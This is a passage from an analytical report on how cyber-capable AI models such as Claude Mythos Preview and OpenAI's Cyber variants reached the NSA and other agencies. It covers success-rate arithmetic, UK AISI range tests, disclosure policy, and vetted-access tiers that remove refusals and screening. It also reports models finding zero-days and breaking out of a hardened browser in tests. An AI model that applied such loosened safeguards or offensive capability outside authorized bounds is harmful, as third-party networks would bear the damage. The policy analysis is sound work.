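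When an agency attacks a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the target. In the table below, an alert ends the operation, and the agency stops after five attempts or its first success. The alert rates are made up for illustration.

| Chance that a failed attempt alerts the target | Success within five attempts, at 30% per attempt | Success within five attempts, at 60% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
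| 0% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

If failures alert the target half the time, an agency with a 30 percent success rate is more likely to be caught than to succeed. Raising that rate to 60 percent matters much more to this agency than to a team testing its own network. At 30 percent, the testing team already has an 83 percent chance of succeeding within five attempts, while the improvement would double the chances of an attacker whose every failure is noticed.

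In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, repeats the common security industry saying that attackers have to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. That may be true of criminals, who can move on to another victim after a failure. But an intelligence agency often wants information from one particular network, and a failed attempt may lead the network's owner to strengthen its defenses.

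The 30 percent figure is also uncertain. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of success within five attempts could be anywhere from about 30 percent to over 99 percent. These estimates assume that attempts are independent, but the same obstacle can stop all of them. In the April tests of Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, and more attempts would not have helped if it kept meeting a problem it could not solve.

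### What the tests leave out

UK AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm. These features were still missing in July 2026, although the institute had said it was building harder ranges with active defenses. It has said it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

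The missing defenses matter most for intelligence collection. A spy agency may want to stay in a network for years, but a run on the range ends when the model reaches its goal, and the tests don't measure whether the network's owner would have noticed. Goldstein reports a security company founder's claim that the model can remain undetected indefinitely, which the UK tests neither support nor contradict. The tests also give the model access to the network at the start, and getting that access can be the hardest part of an operation against a careful target.

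A success rate also does not show whether an agency can use a model secretly. An agency that sends its work to a developer's servers could reveal its targets to the developer. It can avoid this by running the model on its own classified network, or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were about four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. An agency with strict secrecy needs might accept the weaker model. The public results do not cover stealth, though governments may have measured it in classified tests.

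Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to its limit of 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. Some real networks are also poorly defended. Owners of power plants and water systems may go years without updating them, so success against an undefended simulation could help predict how a model would do against some targets that matter to a military.

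### Why fixing flaws can work against an offensive buyer

A zero-day loses much of its value to an attacker once the software's maker releases a fix, because it then works only against systems without the fix. Defenders also learn from the publication what to look for, which may expose an operation that has already used the flaw. An agency that had kept the flaw secret for years could lose its access to several networks within weeks.

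Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to the software's maintainers and has promised to release the details within 135 days of each report. Several companies in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, make products that foreign governments also use. When one of them fixes a flaw, American networks become safer, but American hackers may lose a way into foreign networks. Defense One notes that agencies already stockpile exploits. A program that finds flaws in widely used software is likely to find some that an agency was saving.

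The US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, which notifies the other agencies on a review board. The board includes the Defense Department, the CIA, and civilian departments such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury. Its members weigh the harm others could do with the flaw against its value for intelligence and military operations, and also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If they keep a flaw secret, they review the decision every year.

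According to the charter, disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. The charter allows exceptions, including for flaws that the government learned about under an agreement with a private company that restricts disclosure. The board's decisions are mostly secret, but according to the first public count, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers by May 22, 2026. If agencies use AI models to find flaws on a similar scale, the board may struggle to consider each one separately.

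The process covers only flaws the government knows about. When Anthropic finds a flaw and reports it to a maintainer, nobody on the board can argue for keeping it secret. An agency that finds the same flaw with its own copy of the model would normally have to submit it to the process, but a developer may already have sent the maintainer a report that will make the flaw useless to the agency.

AI also weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret, because the government gains less from a secret that others are likely to discover. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that the maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, presumably because someone else had found them first. As open-weight models improve, foreign governments and criminals will be able to find more of the same flaws. An agency could still make a good case for keeping a flaw secret if few people outside an adversary's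 military use the software.

An offensive agency still has reason to want the model after the published flaws are fixed, because the model can look for more. The published examples show what the model can do, but the agency can't keep using those flaws once they are fixed. Access is most valuable before flaws are fixed, and fixes have been slow. Even by the higher of Anthropic's two counts, fewer than 2 percent of its findings had been fixed after five months. An agency that got the model during that time could search for the same flaws before the rest were fixed.

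## How Claude Mythos Preview went from public warning to use at the NSA

The NSA may have had Mythos Preview before the public had heard of it. One of Axios's two sources on the agency's use of the model said the NSA was among the roughly 40 organizations with access, most of which Anthropic had not named. If all of them had access by April 7, when Anthropic announced the model, the public warning can't have first interested the NSA, though a private briefing might have.

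The evidence for the following months ranges from public statements to claims by anonymous officials. The table lists the main steps and the kind of demand each one suggests.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and mentions talks with US officials | Anthropic's own statement | None stated |
| Mid-April | Agencies ask the White House budget office whether they may use it | Press accounts of the office's email | Mostly defense |
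| April 17 | Anthropic's chief executive meets the White House chief of staff | Statements from both sides | None stated |
| April 19 | Axios reports that the NSA is using the model | Two unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Early May | The NSA is said to be testing it on Microsoft software | Press report | Either |
| Early June | About six Anthropic engineers are said to be working at the NSA | Unnamed sources | Use |
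| June | Intelligence agencies are said to have run it against their own classified systems | Unnamed officials and a senator's remark | Defense |
| August | The NSA is said to be looking for weaknesses in foreign networks | Unnamed sources | Use |
| Unknown | The NSA uses the model in a live operation | Nobody has confirmed this | Use |

### The launch and the briefings

Anthropic announced the model with Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in important software. The company named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also had access. After an initial free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

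The program's stated purpose was defense. Anthropic warned that hacking abilities like these would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. The NSA, as a spy agency, is an odd fit for a group of software maintainers, although it could have joined to protect classified networks.

Anthropic mentioned its talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, then called the appearance of such abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. By this argument, the danger is a reason for the government to want American companies to have the strongest models. But Anthropic did not advertise the model to agencies as a hacking tool. It offered officials help with assessing and reducing risks, and the prices it gave were for Glasswing participants.

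Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark confirmed the following week that the company had briefed the Trump administration, saying "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). A company official whom Defense One did not name said that the offices briefed included CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, and CAISI, the government's model testers. The official said that bringing the government in early "was a priority from the start".

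Neither man's explanation, as reported, involved a sale. They said that officials who protect networks needed time to prepare before other models caught up, which would be true whatever Anthropic hoped to earn. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Clark told a conference the same week that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models to match them a year to a year and a half later. Sellers don't usually say that their competitors are about to catch up, but a short lead does give an agency a reason to hurry, since other people will soon be able to find the same flaws.

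Neither side has published what officials heard in the briefings. This matters most for the offensive capabilities, because the public announcement was almost entirely about defense. The phrase "offensive and defensive" would fit a briefing in which Anthropic showed officials how the model could break into foreign systems, which would look more like a demonstration to a customer. It would also fit one about how criminals or foreign governments might use such a model, which would look more like a warning.

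The first reactions from intelligence agencies were just as ambiguous. A person familiar with the thinking of several agencies told Defense One that they wanted "secure code and to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well". Securing code is defensive, but finding network vulnerabilities could be defensive or offensive, because the person did not say whose networks. Another person familiar with the matter said that NSA analysts were also chatting casually about the release. Even if a few of their colleagues already had the model, many people at the agency seem to have learned about it from the news.

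Others soon cited the danger as a reason for the government to repair relations with Anthropic. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that the government "needs to make amends with Anthropic" and help it protect its models from Chinese thieves. The finding could therefore improve Anthropic's standing in Washington even if the company didn't use it as a selling point.

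### Requests for access and the White House meeting

The clearest sign that the announcement created demand was that some agencies without the model asked the White House budget office about using it. The office replied by email that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios, which credited Bloomberg with first reporting the email. The agencies had reason to ask first because President Trump had told the whole government in February to stop using Anthropic's products, although a federal judge had blocked enforcement of that order in March.

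Most of this demand was probably for defensive use. Axios cited the Energy Department, which was worried about the power grid, and the Treasury, which helps protect the financial system. Neither department's main work includes breaking into foreign networks.

The requests came after the announcement and were for Mythos in particular. Civilian agencies could already buy Anthropic's ordinary models, which were also good at coding, so Mythos's hacking ability probably attracted them. They may also have wanted it because it had the highest scores on Anthropic's coding tests, or because people tend to want a product that a company is holding back. The public doesn't know how many agencies asked or what reasons they gave.

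On April 17 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Two months earlier, Trump had written of Anthropic that his administration "will not do business with them again!" Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and that the administration wanted wider access to the model. Anthropic said that the meeting reflected its commitment to working with the government on responsible AI.

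The company had clearly regained senior officials' attention, in large part because of Mythos. Before the meeting, a White House official told Boak and O'Brien that the administration was talking to advanced AI labs generally, and that any technology the government might use would first need a period of technical evaluation. That official was already treating Mythos as something the government might adopt. Bessent's presence suggests that bank safety was on the agenda, and Axios' sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

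### Reports that the NSA was using the model

Two days later Axios reported that the NSA already had Mythos. One of its two sources said use was also spreading more widely within the Defense Department. Neither source explained what the NSA was doing with the model. Axios noted that other organizations with access were mostly looking for weaknesses in their own systems, but the NSA also breaks into other people's systems, so its use could be different. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

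Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later came closest to confirming the report. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* reports that he told CNBC in an interview that the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones, to understand what the newest could do. His account weakens the claim that the danger finding attracted the NSA's interest, because an agency that tests every frontier model would have tested Mythos even if Anthropic had described it as harmless.

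Anthropic had briefed CISA, but the agency still lacked Mythos on April 21, according to Axios. If fear of AI-powered attacks had decided who got the model, CISA should have been among the first to receive it. The delay does not establish that the offensive customer was given priority, however, because CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and Axios could not determine whether turmoil at the agency explained the delay.

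Curry (2026) reported in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that by May 1 the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software and comparing the results with those of its other tools. The tests could help with both defense and offense, because American agencies and many foreign targets run Microsoft products. They also gave the NSA its own evidence, so it no longer had to rely on what Anthropic had published or said in briefings.

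The NSA may also have chosen Anthropic for a more ordinary reason, a shortage of chips. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run the current models from OpenAI and others, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. Wiles personally approved the arrangement. OpenAI's promise in March to keep agencies like the NSA out of its new Pentagon agreement may have narrowed the choice further.

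If this account is right, a shortage of hardware helped decide which company supplied the NSA. The shortage doesn't explain why the agency wanted Mythos rather than an older Claude model, which would presumably have run on the same chips. The most obvious reason is Mythos's hacking ability.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. They were helping the agency use Mythos and customizing it for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. People familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper they expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor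 deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

This is the best public evidence of demand for use, but everything about the purpose of the work comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. The engineers' presence alone would not show that the NSA planned to attack anyone. A company can't easily support software on a classified network from outside, so an agency that wanted only to scan its own systems might also have asked for help on site.

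Many other outlets repeated the Financial Times report, sometimes with more certainty than it warranted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* had a headline about operations against China and Iran, but the article said only that the NSA could use the model to break into networks there. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* said the offensive use was apparently under way. These articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) was more careful and said the scope of operational use, including any role in offensive missions, was unconfirmed.

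According to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*, a Romanian account of the report, a source close to Anthropic defended the arrangement by arguing that stronger cyber defense required building offensive abilities, because America's adversaries might build similar AI tools. This justification is defensive, but the NSA still wanted the tool in order to break into foreign networks. Anthropic had publicly warned in April that such abilities would spread to dangerous people, and by June someone close to the company was citing a similar threat as a reason to help the NSA prepare for offense.

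Small Wars Journal saw a tension between this work and Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos, that others might turn it into a weapon. The company could answer that it had always intended to choose who got the model, and that a US agency acting under legal authority is a safer user than the public. The limits it had demanded from the Pentagon covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so hacking a foreign government did not clearly break them. But most readers of the Glasswing announcement would not have expected Anthropic's staff to help with such hacking.

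*Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA first tried Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's software, and then began exploring offensive work. The agency's interest in offense may have grown as the defensive tests went well, but an agency that wanted an offensive tool from the beginning would probably have followed the same order, so that it could try the model on safe targets first.

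### Tests on classified systems and the loss of access

The best evidence of defensive use became public by accident in June, when Senator Warner said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) describes a post by The Economist's defense editor, according to which an official later said that Warner had misunderstood what General Rudd told him. The work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

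In another account, an official told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) noted that the official had claimed only that the model found the flaws that fast, not that it could exploit them that fast. The government made this danger finding itself, and Anthropic had no evident part in making it public.

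That month the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew them. Some NSA analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose access to Mythos 5, a newer version of the model. The official who had spoken to The Economist's editor said the red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. But someone else told Defense One the agency might still have access to earlier versions under prior arrangements.

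These details suggest that the NSA had more than one arrangement with Anthropic, and that the one for defensive testing was among those that lapsed. Nobody has said which arrangement covered the engineers in the Financial Times report. If the offensive work had its own permission, readers could learn little about it from Glasswing's published rules.

By August the NSA was trying Mythos on both American military networks and those of adversaries, the New York Times reported. According to a Russian summary of that report, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), the agency had permission for experimental use of several versions of the model. "Experimental" may mean that the NSA was finding ways into foreign networks without yet using them. Antipov also wrote that one unnamed former senior US official had called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament", which implies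 that the model is a weapon the United States needs because its rivals will have their own.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in a speech the same month that AI changes warfare "both on the offensive and defensive sides" and that AI agents were present "in the engagements we are in today", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. He did not name Mythos or say whose agents he meant, so the speech confirms the agency's interest in offensive and defensive uses but not whether Mythos was used in any operation.

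### Whether the warning attracted the agencies

The case supports this claim fairly well for the civilian agencies that asked to use Mythos in April, but weakly for the NSA. An administration official told Axios, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic," and added that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to. No other source has confirmed the first statement for each agency. But Claude had been on classified networks since 2024, so intelligence agencies did not need an alarming announcement to learn that Anthropic's models were useful.

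The NSA almost certainly wanted Mythos for its hacking skill, since Anthropic's earlier models were far worse at building exploits. The agency tests new models itself, so that skill would have interested it even if Anthropic had published nothing. The NSA may have learned from the announcement or the briefing which model to test first, which may have saved it some months. The public evidence can't establish a larger effect.

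The warning had a clearer effect on policy. The administration had ended safety-testing requirements in its first week, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credited Mythos with turning the administration back toward reviewing models before release. Officials were responding to the same ability, sometimes in the same month, whether they wanted to restrict frontier models or use them.

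### Whether Anthropic used the warning to win support

The strongest testimony for this claim comes from a second administration official in the same Axios article, who complained of "fear tactics" and said that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". The official then added, "They're succeeding." The remark carries some weight because the official worked in the government that Anthropic was trying to reach, at a time when agencies were asking for the model. A critic of the company also had little reason to advertise its success, although saying that the tactic worked makes the accusation more serious.

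But the official did not describe any meeting, document or offer, so the remark could reflect direct knowledge or a guess about Anthropic's motives. The phrase "friendly ears" is also vague. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon at the time, over a designation that barred it from military contracts, and it needed allies as well as customers. Support from the Treasury or the White House might have helped it reach a settlement. The remark fits that aim at least as well as it fits an attempt to sell Mythos to the NSA.

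The danger may have been real despite the accusation of fear tactics. Even David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, took this warning seriously. He said that people should always ask whether the company's warnings were a tactic, but that this one was "more on the real side", because models that get better at coding also get better at finding flaws and combining them into attacks.

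The same official also told Axios that the government had a duty to assess every new model and learn how far the technology had come. Officials could hardly assess Mythos without hearing about it, so although the briefings discussed offense, they are weak evidence of a sales motive.

The reported work at the NSA is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to supply the offensive ability it had warned about. The public doesn't know whether the NSA asked for the engineers after running its own tests or Anthropic offered them during the spring briefings. In the second case, the danger finding was part of a pitch. Nobody has published a contract or a price for the NSA's access, and an agency that joined through Glasswing may have used the model for free at first, so it may be premature to call the arrangement a sale as of spring 2026.

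## How developers offer restricted cyber models to governments

The NSA reportedly got a team of the developer's engineers with Mythos, but few other agencies that want a restricted cyber model will. Most are more likely to apply to a program that also serves banks, utilities and security companies. OpenAI's is the easiest to follow because the company has run it since February 2026 and published many of its rules.

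When a model reaches a danger threshold, the developer makes the public version refuse many hacking requests. People who protect networks run into the same refusals, because proving that a flaw is real can require the same code an attacker would write. The developer then offers a less restricted version to users it has vetted. Government agencies are natural candidates because the developer can easily confirm who they are and they usually have a legal mandate for the work.

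### From a danger rating to a list of approved users

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's first model rated "High" in cybersecurity to February of that year. That month OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted users make requests that the public version would refuse. Individuals apply through ChatGPT and organizations go through OpenAI's sales channels, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI products. An agency's request for a less restricted model may therefore reach the company as a sales inquiry.

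The refusals began before the "High" rating. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company added cyber safeguards to its products in 2025 and argues that such measures "cannot wait for a single future threshold". OpenAI has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since the rating, but it would probably have needed some kind of vetted access even without the rating.

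On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI opened the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyze compiled software without the source code. Only customers in the highest tiers could get it. OpenAI promised to use objective criteria and said that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

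In a statement for Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI criticized unnamed people who wanted to limit advanced cyber abilities to "a very small group of approved partners". Anthropic had done roughly that by choosing about 50 partners for Project Glasswing. OpenAI's criticism was both a safety argument and a sales argument against a competitor whose model most agencies could not get.

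### What the less restricted versions do

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs the flawed version. GPT-5.5 with vetted access writes the attack. When the user asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 with vetted access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to do it and tests the tool by breaking into a practice server.

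OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. An agency that obtained the Cyber version in May therefore benefited more from fewer refusals than from added hacking skill.

In August OpenAI reorganized its vetted access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them specialized cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

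| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue switches off the automatic screening that OpenAI puts around its general models. The models still refuse many requests because OpenAI trained them to, which is why Blue makes little difference on this test. OpenAI designed the test around attack techniques, so it is a poor guide to ordinary defensive work, where Blue probably helps more. The test also counts whether a model responds without checking whether the response works.

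GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage in skill was much less consistent. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. On the harder ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limits, and GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse at finding flaws and writing them up.

The next specialized model may have changed this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, first to a limited number of Red customers, and claimed that it outperformed the company's general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed two accounts of its most striking result, which an agency would value very differently. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while TechCrunch described patches for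 948 "potential issues".

### Who qualifies, and what stays off limits

OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A national agency can meet most of these conditions more easily than a freelance researcher.

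Monitoring may be harder for an agency to accept. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit its most permissive models for customers whose activity it cannot see, including those whose requests it does not store. An intelligence agency looking for weaknesses in a foreign network would want that privacy. Under its agreement for classified Pentagon systems, OpenAI runs its own safeguards and employees with security clearances stay involved, which suggests a possible compromise.

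In May OpenAI said that vetted users would still be unable to use its models for credential theft, stealth, malware deployment, persistence (staying inside a network after breaking in) or attacks on third parties' systems. An agency that breaks into foreign networks needs most of these abilities, and it won't have the network owner's permission even if its own government has authorized the work. OpenAI's published rules therefore suit agencies that want the models for defense, and an agency that wanted them for espionage would presumably need separate terms.

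The limits have loosened, however. To advertise GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI showed it answering a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protections and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief can sometimes use them in place of a password. Security testers have legitimate reasons to want such a tool, but it comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI had listed as off limits three months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Red as covering offensive tasks, which in the security industry usually means attacking a system with its owner's consent.

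### The April briefings and the March promise

On April 21, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 cyber defense practitioners from across the federal government, including national security agencies. Most oversaw day-to-day cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the audience the company hoped to work with departments on their most important uses.

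OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes alliance that week to get them vetted and signed up. This is better evidence of selling than anything public about Anthropic's briefings on Mythos, because OpenAI was showing a product to likely users and helping them apply. Nobody has reported that it discussed prices.

The April briefings came seven weeks after OpenAI promised to keep the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies out of its agreement for classified systems. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company said its additions to that agreement would prevent domestic spying and collaboration with the NSA. The briefings did not clearly break the promise. The promise covered only that agreement, OpenAI had said that serving those agencies would require a new one, and Axios did not name the agencies that attended.

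But an ally's cyber defenders can be part of its spy service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, belongs to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. If OpenAI signed up such an organization, it would be supplying a signals-intelligence agency, even if only the defensive side used the model.

OpenAI's position on safeguards is harder to reconcile with its later products. In its March statement, it said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, and it criticized other labs for relying on usage policies instead. By September its approved Daybreak customers included defense organizations, and Daybreak Blue removes the automatic screening of cyber requests. OpenAI could reply that its statement was mainly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it still monitors Daybreak users. Readers of the statement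 would still have expected the Pentagon to get a more restricted product than the one OpenAI now offers to approved defenders.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff that spring. An aide told Axios that the sessions covered the models' implications for critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). OpenAI said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week and one for the White House. Committee staff advise the lawmakers who oversee the agencies that buy models. Anthropic described its session as part of regular briefings on what its models can do and what that means for national security.

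### Astra and the "Critical" rating

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating on September 1. A model reaches that level if it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI wrote this definition to identify an unacceptable risk, but it also describes a tool that an offensive cyber unit might want.

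Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra found and used two zero-days while working on that test. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI noted that its published benchmark results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a less restricted version than ordinary customers would get.

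OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This was close to the approach it had criticized in April, and the company conceded that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The testers included the US government, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). OpenAI would not name the organizations involved, so the public doesn't know whether they protect networks or attack them.

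### What agencies have received, and whether they pay

Federal agencies could start getting GPT-5.5-Cyber in late April. By September, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces, including unnamed defense and law enforcement organizations, had approval to use Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and UK AISI, but for testing.

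Under OpenAI's agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, every verified government entity qualifies for Daybreak Blue, the tier for ordinary defense, at half the commercial price. Government defenders can also apply for Daybreak Red, the tier that helps build exploits, but OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) lists it at the full commercial price. The agreement also cut the monthly ChatGPT license fee from $15 per user to nothing and runs until the end of 2028.

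In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training and support, mainly for organizations with little money, such as water utilities and local governments. By comparison, the Pentagon had obligated $2 million under its 2025 award to the company. OpenAI may hope that some recipients of the subsidies will become paying customers. Forlini reports that the company treats cyber defense as an essential source of income and expects its new head of revenue to concentrate on it.

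Allied governments have also received access. In June, OpenAI announced partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and European Union institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The timing helped OpenAI because Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US government over access to its newest models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that Poland's cyber response team found six in software from the router maker MikroTik. The software makers released fixes for all ten. These cases are good evidence of demand for defense, because an agency that wanted flaws for its own attacks would have had reason to keep them secret.

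NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month while protecting the alliance's networks. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. The agents were for "cyber operations", a phrase that can include attacks. Dylan Browne, who heads the communications agency, said that studying its use of the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, so NATO may not have settled on OpenAI as a long-term supplier.

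Anthropic continued to choose its partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore seems to have chosen them by how much damage an attack on them could do. Some maintain software that governments depend on, so those governments can benefit without using the model themselves. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before expanding the program, and that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release.

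### Whether the rating or the demonstration did the selling

A developer's cyber model and general model can have the same danger rating, so the rating doesn't explain why an agency would choose the cyber model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated "High", and the clearest difference between them is how often they refuse requests. A developer can demonstrate that difference to the people who would use the model, as OpenAI did in April. The practitioners who attended probably already knew about the problem of refusals, since frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

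The military's interest in fewer refusals seems to predate the April demonstration. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites lawsuit records showing that the department wanted "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a document about the Pentagon's expanded agreement with OpenAI, which the two sides negotiated early in 2026. OpenAI said the phrase came from a draft it had rejected and was not in the signed contract. The Pentagon first told The Intercept that the document was final and later called it a draft, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*.

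On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept, and they may have had nothing to do with hacking. Still, if the Pentagon already wanted fewer refusals, OpenAI did not need a finding of dangerous capabilities to create that demand.

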